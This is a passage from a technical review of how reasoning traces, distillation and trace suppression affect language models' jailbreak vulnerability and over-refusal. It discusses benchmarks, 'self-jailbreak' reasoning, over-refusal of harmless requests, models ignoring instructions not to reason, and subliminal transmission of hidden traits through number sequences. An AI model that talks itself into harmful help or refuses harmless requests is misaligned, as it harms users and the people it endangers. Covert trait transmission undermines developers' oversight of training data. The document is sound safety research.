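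| Training responses | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: attack success | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: over-refusal | Qwen3-14B: attack success | Qwen3-14B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.3% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| R1's ordinary traces | 38.0% | 2.7% | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| R1's traces, written under detailed safety instructions | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o's short traces | 7.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 6.0% |
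| One fixed refusal after an empty trace | 63.3% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The second and third rows have the same teacher, and a safety filter approved the responses in both, so most of the difference between them must come from how R1 wrote its responses. The filter may also have kept somewhat different prompts in each set. The over-refusal results would probably be worse on another benchmark, because the 100 harmless training requests came from the same benchmark as the test.

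Zhang, Loye and colleagues trace much of the problem to a pattern they call weak vacillation. The model correctly rejects the core request, such as how to make a bomb, but hesitates over the harmless-looking framing, such as whether to play the character the prompt asks for. The safety filter doesn't catch this pattern, and its share of the data rose from 33% to 66% after filtering. In a test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 250 examples per arm, removing all the other risky patterns didn't help. Removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

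This result is good evidence that the contents of a trace matter even when both the trace and the answer look safe. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hesitation itself, because traces in which the teacher hesitates over a character probably come from prompts that include one, so removing those traces also changes the set of prompts. Having the teacher rewrite its traces for the same 250 prompts would be a cleaner test.

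The researchers also conclude that short traces work about as well as long ones. But GPT-4o wrote the short traces and R1 wrote the long ones, so the comparison changes the teacher as well as the length.

### Changing the teacher

Zhang, Loye and colleagues swapped teachers within each type of trace, but only for the 7-billion-weight student. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced R1, attack success fell from 38.0% to 30.0% with ordinary traces but rose from 6.7% to 14.7% with traces written under the safety instructions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o for the short traces, attack success rose from 7.3% to 14.7%. Each swap changed the rate by 7 or 8 points, while the safety instructions lowered it by 31 points with R1 and 15 with Gemini. For this student, how the teacher wrote its traces mattered more than which teacher wrote them. Because Gemini produced a safer student than R1 in one condition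 and a less safe one in the other, a single swap can't show which teacher is safer to learn from.

Lee and colleagues trained two students of similar size, from different families, on each other's responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved its safety average by 14.3 points when it learned from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 8.0 points when it learned from its own responses. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on a set of reasoning tests when it learned from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A change of teacher can therefore improve safety scores but leave the student unfit for its intended use, so each arm of the experiment also needs a capability test.

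### Safe answers that make a student less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that training a model on examples of refusal can make it less safe. They collected OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three instruct models on them, without its reasoning traces. The table gives the share of prompts on a separate multilingual test that got an unsafe response.

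| Student | Before training | All of o1-mini's responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama was within the variation between random seeds, but the other two rises were not. o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

The researchers mainly suspect what they call boundary responses, in which o1-mini engaged carefully with a sensitive request but stopped short of anything harmful. A judge model classified about a third of the responses this way. When the researchers trained only on short, simple refusals, two of the students became safer than they were before training. The suspected problem with boundary responses resembles weak vacillation, since in both cases the student may have learned to engage with harmful requests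 without learning where the teacher would stop.

The simple refusals made up only about 57% of the data, though, and were responses to a different mix of prompts. Training another model on a random sample of the same size would show whether the boundary responses caused the extra damage or whether training on less data did less damage.

### Forgetting, filtering and templates

Training a model on anything new can weaken what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned small instruct models on ordinary, harmless instructions. Gemma-2-2B's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when it learned from a larger Gemma model, and to 53.2% when it instead trained on the dataset's reference answers without a teacher.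 Without the second run, an investigator might have attributed the increase to the teacher.

A useful control is a student trained on the starting checkpoint's own answers to the same prompts, because it goes through fine-tuning but has nothing new to imitate. Lee and colleagues ran something similar with Qwen3-8B, keeping only answers that passed a safety filter. The model's safety average rose only slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3.

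The same study explains how filtering can distort the set of prompts. SafeChain's rule kept a prompt only if all five of the teacher's responses were safe. If the teacher answers a prompt safely with probability p, and its responses are independent, the prompt survives with probability p^5. A prompt that the teacher answers safely 90% of the time survives 59% of the time, and one that it answers safely half the time survives only 3% of the time. The student's training data therefore includes few of the prompts that the teacher often answers unsafely, which are probably the most instructive. Different prompts also survive for different teachers, so the investigator should train both arms only on prompts that survive for both.

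Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied the chat template, the special markers that show a model where each turn begins and ends. They distilled each student with and without the template and tested every student with it. Gemma's attack success rate rose to 19.2% after distillation without the template and to 51.4% after distillation with it. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the Qwen student's rate went from 17.7% to 17.8% without the template and to 30.8% with it.

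Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the damage depends on both the teacher and the student using the template, although they conclude that the student's template drives it. Gemma's rate showed a large increase only when both used the template. When only the student did, the rate was 18.3%, slightly lower than when neither did. Students trained without the template also improved less at following instructions, so they may have stayed safer partly because the training changed them less.

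A distillation experiment should use one template throughout. This takes some care when only one arm has reasoning traces, because reasoning models mark the start and end of a trace with special tokens. Short-answer examples can include the same markers around an empty trace or leave them out. Either is defensible, but the choice affects what the student learns, so the investigator should report it.

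### Hidden transmission of traits

A teacher can also pass on traits that are not visible in its responses. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the investigator tells a teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. The investigator then removes anything that isn't a number and trains a student on the sequences. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned cats.

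Researchers disagree about when this happens. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. They found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also weakened when the test used a different system prompt from training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found no such peak. With about 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait, but it needed far more data.

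The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transmission between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transmission between unrelated models by running thousands of students under many settings. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the architectures differed, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. Transmission between unrelated models seems possible but weak.

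Most of this evidence concerns preferences such as favourite animals, so it is uncertain how much refusal behaviour transfers the same way. The possibility still complicates experiments that compare teachers. If teacher A shares the student's base model and teacher B does not, a difference between the arms could come from hidden transmission as well as from the content of the text. In Lee and colleagues' self-generated data, teacher and student match as closely as possible, since the teacher is a copy of the student with an added instruction to refuse.

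*Beyond Owls* (2026) uses a control that investigators could borrow. A teacher with extra training in counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student trained on its answers got better at counting letters. A control student was trained with the same prompts, settings and seed, but on answers from the teacher model before its extra training, and its accuracy stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a student from the unrelated Nemotron family, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. In a safety experiment, the equivalent control student would train on answers from the teacher's starting checkpoint.

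### One recipe, one checkpoint

Even an experiment that avoids all of these problems estimates the effect of only one recipe on one starting checkpoint. When Lee and colleagues trained several students on SafeChain's data, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmful-response rate on StrongReject fell from 54.0% to 46.3%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Both results could be sound, because the same traces can reduce harmful responses in a student that often gives them and increase them in one that rarely does. Similarly, the fixed refusal in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiment did nothing for one student but nearly eliminated successful attacks on another.

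Repeating an arm with more seeds does not show whether the result depends on the starting checkpoint, because every seed starts from the same weights. The investigator would have to repeat the experiment from other checkpoints. Settings such as the learning rate are also part of the training recipe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that attack success was higher both when they lowered their chosen rate and when they raised it. The harmless examples matter as much. Leaving out the 100 harmless requests reduced attack success to 2% or less, but raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%.

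A distillation result also can't show what RL would have done, because the outcome of RL depends on which responses the student samples and how the reward scores them. If a student becomes less safe after training on traces, RL from the same starting checkpoint might reduce safety by the same amount or not at all.

Lee and colleagues included an RL arm for Qwen3-0.6B, using GRPO with a reward for safe responses and correct formatting. GRPO improved the safety average from 48.2 to 37.0 (lower is safer). Supervised fine-tuning on the student's own filtered responses reached 29.7 in about a seventh of the time. This result from one small model counts against any general claim that safe reasoning requires GRPO, such as the one in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, though longer RL training or a different reward might have reversed the order.

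Because this arm rewarded safety, it can't show what happens when a developer rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems. The wide spread among the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models suggests that the choice of reward matters a lot. To test whether RL on mathematics weakens refusals, an investigator has to run RL with that mathematics reward from the same checkpoint as the other arms.

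## Turning reasoning off in the same model

A distillation experiment needs a new training run for every arm. To measure only the runtime effect of reasoning, an investigator can instead test one reasoning model with and without its reasoning trace. Because the weights stay the same, this removes most of the confounders in a family comparison. Running the model locally also lets the investigator use the same decoding settings in both tests and avoid provider filters.

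Even when the weights are the same, differences in training can confound a comparison between modes. Developers of hybrid models train the thinking and no-thinking modes on different example responses, which may include different refusals. If they do, switching modes would change the refusal behavior the model learned for each mode, as well as turning the reasoning trace on or off.

Suppressing reasoning may also give a poor picture of how the model behaves without it. A model suddenly forced to answer immediately might refuse everything or write nonsense, and a judge that checks only for harmful content would score both as safe.

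### Five ways to change the trace

| Method | What the investigator does | What changes besides reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking block | Writes the markers that open and close the trace, with nothing between them, and lets the model continue | The model may never have seen an empty trace in training |
| Forced short thought | Puts one ready-made sentence in the trace and closes it | The sentence may favour helping or refusing |
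| Forced longer thinking | Removes the closing marker whenever the model writes it, sometimes adding a word such as "Wait" | The added word suggests doubt, and the model continues past its usual stopping point |
| Thinking toggle | Uses the developer's own switch | The two modes may have learned from different examples |
| Cutting and resampling | Stops a trace partway, closes it and samples several answers | The model answers from an unfinished thought |

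All of these methods except the toggle require the investigator to write part of the model's output, which usually requires having the weights. OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, so outsiders can't edit it. They can only use the settings OpenAI offers or ask the model not to reason.

With any of these methods, the judge should score only the final answer. If it also scores the reasoning trace, the model could look safer with reasoning off just because there is less text in which to find harm.

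### Shorter and longer traces in R1's students

Jiang and colleagues tried the first three methods on the six original R1 students. For the short thought, they used a sentence saying that the model can answer "without thinking much". To lengthen the trace, they removed the closing marker, stopping after ten removals or once the trace reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses for two of the students.

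| Student and test | Usual trace | Empty block | Short thought | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

With an empty reasoning block, the 7-billion-weight student gave an unsafe response to only one of StrongReject's 310 requests at temperature 0. Safety also improved at temperature 0.6. When the researchers sampled five responses to each of 60 requests, the share of requests with five safe responses rose from 15.0% to 96.7%.

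Longer thinking also helped, though only slightly for this student. All six students scored higher on both tests when their traces were either removed or extended. This is hard to explain if reasoning simply makes these models safer or less safe, because removing it and extending it should then have opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a safety "instinct" that works best without a trace, and that a very long trace allows a model to reconsider. Safety could follow this U-shaped curve, but removing the trace and lengthening it may also help for unrelated reasons. The added "Wait" might prompt the model to question what it has just written, whatever the length of the trace. Ri and colleagues lengthened the traces of four other models by blocking the closing marker, without inserting a word, and judged only the final answers. The models' behaviour hardly changed.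 Because the two studies used different models, this doesn't refute the U-shaped account, but it suggests that length alone may not be what helped the models distilled from R1.

The scoring method probably explains part of the gain from the empty block. When Jiang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately on StrongReject, 22.4% of the responses from R1 and its students combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. If the judge counts such a response as unsafe, deleting the trace makes it count as safe even if the answer stays the same. But only 63.5% of the answers were safe when judged alone, so scoring alone can't explain a rise to nearly 100%.

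The student does no reasoning of its own with either the empty block or the short thought, yet on WildJailbreak the 7-billion-weight student was safe 89.2% of the time with the empty block and 64.0% with the short thought. Its runtime effect on the share of safe responses is therefore −39.6 points by the first method and −14.4 by the second. Both estimates are negative, but using only one method would not show how much of the effect came from the way the trace was suppressed.

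The most serious gap in the evidence is that neither test includes harmless requests, so they can't measure over-refusal. If all the safe responses to StrongReject were refusals, the empty block raised the 7-billion-weight student's harmful-refusal rate by 63.3 points, and Cal improved only if over-refusal rose by less than that.

The smallest student may be over-refusing. DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, and it went from 19.2% safe on StrongReject to 95.2% with an empty block. So small a model is unlikely to have become that good at recognising harm once it stopped reasoning. Perhaps its training data paired very short or empty traces with refusals, so that an empty trace became a cue to refuse. Testing the student on harmless requests with the same empty block would show whether this is right.

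### The Qwen3 toggle

Qwen3's hybrid models avoid some of these problems because Alibaba trained them to answer with or without reasoning. Three groups have compared the safety of the text models with reasoning switched on and off. Latif and colleagues tested four small models on mostly undisguised harmful requests. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tested three larger ones on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each mode.

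| Qwen3 size (billion weights) | Latif and colleagues: thinking off | Thinking on | Mao and colleagues: thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% | | |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% | | |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% | | |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14 | | | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32 | | | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Thinking raised the unsafe rate in all seven comparisons, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points in the first set and 3.3 to 10.6 in the second. Only the 1.7-point increase could easily be due to chance. Even the 3.3-point increase for the 14-billion-parameter model is about twice its standard error.

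Latif and colleagues still found increases of 1.7 to 9.2 points when they compared only prompts that got an answer in both modes. Compliance was also higher with thinking on at every model size when they scored the answers with SORRY-Bench's own judge model. However, they compressed the weights of the two larger models to 4 bits but not those of the two smaller ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between modes, but it makes their results a poor guide to how the effect changes with size.

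In *SafeRBench*, by contrast, the effect of thinking depended on model size. On 1,128 harmful queries, thinking made the mid-sized models safer but the largest hybrid, with 235 billion weights, less safe. *SafeRBench* attributes the extra risk to an "always-help" tendency in very capable models. Only one model of that size supports the claim, so something peculiar to its training could explain the result equally well.

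The disagreement about mid-sized models probably comes from what each group measured. *SafeRBench* used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and again for how practical it would be to carry out, while the other two groups counted unsafe answers. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical model with thinking off gives dangerous answers to 20 of 100 requests, each rated 3 for risk, and refuses the rest. With thinking on, it gives mildly risky answers to 30, each rated 1, and refuses the rest. The share of unsafe answers rises from 20% to 30%, while the average risk falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

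*SafeRBench* also reports that mid-sized models refuse more often with thinking on, which this example can't explain. But the paper detects refusals by searching for set phrases. If thinking makes a model more likely to apologise explicitly and less likely to change the subject, the measured refusal rate will rise even if the model helps just as often.

Changing the judge can have a far larger effect than switching reasoning on or off. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 41.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts in the test by Mao and colleagues. Ri and colleagues found that it complied with 85.7% of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Mao and colleagues used Llama-Guard, which looks for unsafe content, while Ri and colleagues used classifiers that decide whether the model refused. A jailbreak prompt may ask for a story with a harmful request hidden inside, and a model that writes the story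 without including anything dangerous has complied without giving a harmful answer.

The prompts also differ. About a third of the queries in *SafeRBench* are low-risk, which its labelling instructions describe as curiosity-driven and academic. Thinking might help a model answer those queries carefully and still make it more vulnerable to WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

None of the three groups compared thinking on and off on harmless requests, so they can't tell whether thinking makes Qwen3 worse at recognising harm or just more willing to help with everything. Ri and colleagues did include harmless requests, and their results for Qwen3-8B favour the second explanation.

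### What the first token predicts

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Their correlational evidence and their evidence from interventions support different conclusions.

The correlational evidence comes from a classifier that predicts refusals from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. With refusals and compliant answers weighted equally, it was right 76% to 88% of the time. A second classifier that saw only the word at that position did little better than chance, so the information must be in the internal state. Classifiers trained on the model's state as it read the prompt predicted refusals only weakly for most of the prompt, but their accuracy rose sharply at the end.

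They infer that the decision is strongly encoded before any visible thinking. The classifier shows that the outcome is predictable at that point, but the trace may still affect it. Similarly, a student still needs to work through a mathematics problem even if its difficulty predicts whether they will solve it.

The classifier may also have learned to recognize which benchmark a prompt came from, rather than what the model would decide. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the prompts from one harmless benchmark and 3% from another, so a classifier that could only identify the benchmark would still predict many of its refusals. Testing the classifier on prompts from a benchmark it had not seen in training would help rule this out.

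### What happens when the trace changes

To find out whether the trace matters, Ri and colleagues intervened on it. For each prompt they drew eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the disagreement among them is:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and averages 0.875 when each answer is a coin flip. A split of seven to one gives 0.44. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, so most sets of eight answers were unanimous or nearly so. The average fell further at later cuts.

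The researchers conclude that a model mostly continues in the direction set by the opening of its trace, so the first fifth of the trace could matter a great deal. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' earlier finding that how a trace began could decide whether a distilled model helped with identity theft. Even when answers generated from the same opening agree, a different opening might have led to a different answer.

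Disagreement can also be low at two cuts even when the answers at those cuts differ. A model could give eight compliant answers when a trace is cut at 20% and eight refusals when the trace is complete, and the disagreement would be 0 both times. Comparing q at the two cuts for each trace would reveal such reversals.

In a finer test, the researchers had three language models label each sentence in a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once. The researchers cut each of these traces just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 answers from each point. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already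 agreed.

This result is relevant to Mao and colleagues' explanation of why thinking does harm. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed, and 93.7% of R1's, the model had first identified the request as risky in its reasoning trace. They call this self-jailbreak, because the model appears to talk itself out of refusing. In over half of these cases, it concluded that adding a warning to its answer was enough.

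But the same text could appear if the model was going to comply anyway. The sentence-level results suggest that many such reversals in the reasoning don't affect the answer, although those that did nearly always moved it in the direction of the text. Cutting off the traces labelled as self-jailbreak just before the reversal would show how many of the reversals affected the answer.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off gives the most direct estimate of the runtime effect, and 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same verdict. Ri and colleagues took the majority verdict of 32 responses to each prompt in each mode. A majority verdict can hide a large change, since a prompt that goes from 55% refusals to 95% still counts as refused. They therefore repeated the analysis using refusal rates and found the same overall pattern, with Phi-4-Reasoning a mild exception.

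In these four models, thinking mainly changed how readily the model refused. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, perhaps because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies. The other three tended to comply with more of both. No model improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

Reducing both errors is a stricter standard than raising Cal, as another of their experiments shows. Following a published method called SafePath, they started each trace with "Let's think about safety first" and let the model continue. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 30.7% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The researchers treat this as a trade of one error for the other, but Cal rose from 0.08 to 0.20. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the same sentence lowered Cal from 0.14 to −0.04.

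The SafePath result also limits what we can conclude from the classifier. With the same weights and prompts, adding five words at the start of the trace changed Olmo's attack success rate by 40 points. The trace can evidently control the outcome, even if a model usually writes one that agrees with its initial leaning when nothing is added.

### Checking the suppressed state

One way to test whether removing a model's reasoning trace also removes its reasoning is to check whether reasoning appears in the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older instruct model. The table gives the average length of each model's answers and the total number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" in them.

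| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off: tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: tokens | Qwen3-8B: "wait" and similar | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: "wait" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 958 | 703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 4,062 | 1,729 | 184 | 0 |
| GPQA (science) | 1,365 | 775 | 616 | 0 |

Some leakage clearly occurs, but it is small compared with the trace itself. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B wrote 83,703 of these words on MATH500. The researchers also used a language model to look for reasoning in the no-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models, and it found some in 92% to 100% of them. That figure is less informative, because they didn't run the same check on an ordinary instruct model, which would also show its working on a mathematics problem. At least one of their prompts also told the model to reason step by step.

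Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ in much more than hybrid training, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training one copy of a Qwen2.5 model on direct answers only and another on a mixture of direct answers and answers with reasoning traces. On MATH500 with thinking off, the direct-only copy averaged 430 tokens and never wrote "wait" or a similar word, while the hybrid copy averaged 2,971 tokens and wrote such words 64,622 times. On AIME24, the hybrid copy wrote only one such word, so leakage can vary greatly between sets of questions.

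An investigator therefore has to measure leakage on the safety prompts. Leakage may matter less on these prompts than in mathematics, because reasoning that appears after the opening sentence usually comes too late to affect whether the model helps or refuses. Reading the opening sentences of a sample of no-thinking answers would show whether the model weighs the request before it decides.

An investigator can also check whether the model was trained on the suppressed format. Qwen3 was, since its developers first taught it to reason and then trained it on the reasoning and non-reasoning modes together. Olmo 3 Think probably wasn't, which is why Karouzos and colleagues called its empty trace out-of-distribution. If the developer hasn't said, the investigator can compare two methods of suppression, an empty block and a neutral short thought. Similar scores would suggest that the format isn't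 responsible for the result. A 25-point difference, like that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on WildJailbreak, means that the suppressed score depends heavily on the method.

The investigator should also confirm that the model still performs well on harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B does so on mathematics, scoring 82.9% on MATH500 with thinking off and 92.8% with it on. Some loss is normal because reasoning helps with mathematics, so a fairer comparison is with an instruct model of similar size, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 59.9%.

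Ordinary tasks can show whether the model still works with reasoning turned off, but only harmless requests on sensitive subjects can show whether it now refuses too much. The decoding tests on R1's students included neither. If a student with an empty reasoning block still answered most harmless questions on sensitive subjects, its 99.7% on StrongReject would show that it can recognise harmful requests without a reasoning trace. If it refused most of those harmless questions, the empty block would have made it more likely to refuse requests in general.

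## Asking a model not to reason

Evaluators of closed models can't edit the reasoning trace, so they need a setting that turns reasoning off, and several of the newest models have none. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for its testing tool Inspect, lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the models that always reason. GPT-6 Astra's API returns an error when an evaluator requests no reasoning. For Opus 5.5, Inspect leaves the setting out and the model reasons as usual, so an evaluator might not notice that the request had no effect.

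Often the only remaining option is to ask the model not to reason. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) distinguishes such instructions, which go in the prompt, from settings that developers train into a model. An empty thinking block lets the investigator control whether there is a reasoning trace, but a model that is told not to reason may do so anyway. The instruction might also change the answer without changing the reasoning.

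Models often fail to follow such instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many leading reasoning models appear to follow instructions in their answers but break them in their reasoning traces. In one example, R1 answered correctly but broke a word limit on its reasoning. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports that in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), no model controlled its trace as instructed more than 15.4% of the time.

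### The seven-model experiment

The 18-model study used this method to separate the effects of training from those of reasoning at runtime. The researchers tested seven reasoning models normally, then tested them again on the same prompts with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) telling them to "answer directly without step-by-step reasoning".

| Model | Cal, normal | Cal, told not to reason | Change | Complied, according to the study |
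|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.22 | No |
| QwQ 32B | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 | No |
| o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.23 | Yes |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.17 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.02 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.22 | −0.31 | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.28 | No |

The researchers set aside the five models that kept reasoning and interpreted the results from the other two. They took o4-mini's drop as a sign that its safety depends on reasoning at runtime, and Gemini's stable score as a sign that its safety is in the weights. They call these findings preliminary but also describe the two results as "a clean ablation", meaning a test that removes one component and changes nothing else.

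On this reading, the developer comparing o4-mini with GPT-4.1 Mini would keep the trace and look for the problem in the training. If the trace raises o4-mini's Cal by 0.23, the training and the confounders together have to account for a deficit of about 0.59, which is the observed 0.36 plus the 0.23 that the trace offsets.

### The models that kept reasoning

The best evidence against this reading comes from the five models that the researchers set aside, which kept reasoning despite the instruction. Their Cal fell by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.125 for the two models that complied. Four of the five fell by more than 0.14, the smallest change the study's test can reliably detect. If the instruction affected refusals only by removing reasoning, these five models should have changed very little.

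The scores of the two models that complied changed by −0.23 and −0.02, both within the range of −0.31 to −0.02 for the other five. Whether a model complied therefore doesn't help predict how much its score changed. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, which come from the same developer as o4-mini, reportedly still reasoned, but their scores fell further than o4-mini's. QwQ also kept reasoning, and its score changed by the same amount as Gemini's.

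The five models may have obeyed in part. If R1 wrote a much shorter trace, for example, lost reasoning could still explain some of its drop. The study gives no trace lengths for the suppressed runs, so this is possible. But then "complied" and "did not comply" would be the wrong categories, and the two models that complied would no longer be a clean test.

The wording of the instruction is another likely cause, since "Answer directly" tells the model to answer and could discourage it from refusing. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how strictly a prompt required a response. Models judging whether text was offensive tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force an answer. The effect was smaller for judgements of politeness and almost absent for a task about logical relations between sentences. None of these tasks involved requests for dangerous help, so the size of the effect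 may be different for such requests.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing only the system prompt could substantially raise or lower refusal rates on harmless requests. Its prompts told the model to put helpfulness before safety or the reverse, which is a much stronger instruction than "answer directly". Still, both papers show that an instruction can change refusals even when it isn't about reasoning.

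### The statistics of non-compliance

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign patients a drug and some don't take it. Comparing those who took it with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who take their medicine may differ in other ways that affect their health. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993 working paper, published in a statistics journal in 1996) sets out what researchers can estimate in such cases.

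The simplest quantity is the effect of the instruction, which is the average change in score across all models that received it, whether or not they obeyed. In the seven-model experiment, this is −0.18. It measures how adding this system prompt changes these models' scores, but not the effect of reasoning.

The second quantity is the effect among compliers, the models that normally reason and stop when told to. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this the local average treatment effect. Let c be the share of models that comply, E(c) the average change among them, and E(n) the average change among the rest. Then:

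average change = c × E(c) + (1 − c) × E(n)

To get from the first quantity to the second, the investigator has to assume that the instruction acts only through reasoning. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. If it holds, the instruction has no effect on a model whose reasoning it doesn't change, so E(n) is zero and:

E(c) = average change / c

For example, suppose an investigator gives the instruction to ten models, five of them stop reasoning, and the average Cal falls by 0.10. The five that kept reasoning contributed nothing to the fall, so the effect among the five compliers is −0.10 / 0.5, or −0.20. The calculation also assumes that the instruction doesn't cause any model to start reasoning, which seems safe here.

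Applying the formula to the seven-model experiment gives −0.18 / (2/7), or about −0.63. This can't be right, because the two compliers' average Cal only fell from about 0.50 before the instruction to 0.37 afterwards. A fall of 0.63 would have left them at −0.13, refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Rearranging the first equation shows where the error comes from:

average change / c = E(c) + E(n) × (1 − c) / c

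−0.625 = −0.125 + (−0.20 × 2.5)

The last term contributes 0.50 of the 0.63, and it comes entirely from the models that kept reasoning. Low compliance makes this error worse. The formula multiplies the average change among these models by 2.5 when two out of seven models comply, and would multiply it by 9 if only one out of ten did.

The 18-model study avoids this calculation by using only the two compliers, but its interpretation still depends on the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the instruction affects the score only by stopping the model from reasoning. o4-mini's drop of 0.23 combines the effect of not reasoning with any direct effect of the instruction's wording. Results from the other models suggest that this direct effect is not zero.

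The five models that kept reasoning changed by −0.20 on average. Subtracting this from o4-mini's change of −0.23 would leave −0.03 as the effect of losing its reasoning, but this assumes that the instruction's wording affects every model equally. The changes in the five models ranged from −0.02 to −0.31. If the wording's direct effect on o4-mini could be anywhere in that range, the effect of losing its reasoning could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.08. The experiment is therefore consistent with reasoning helping o4-mini a lot, having no effect or doing slight harm.

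### Whether the two models complied

The study's table marks whether each model complied, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided. Checking whether the response includes a reasoning trace would work for R1, which returns its trace, but not for o4-mini. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, which documents the service the researchers used, says that OpenAI's o-series models do not return their reasoning. Users can also choose a setting that hides other models' reasoning without turning it off.

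The researchers must have received some text from o4-mini, because they classified 26% of its traces as deliberative. This text may have been a summary, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that users can request summaries of the hidden reasoning. A missing summary would be weak evidence that o4-mini had stopped reasoning.

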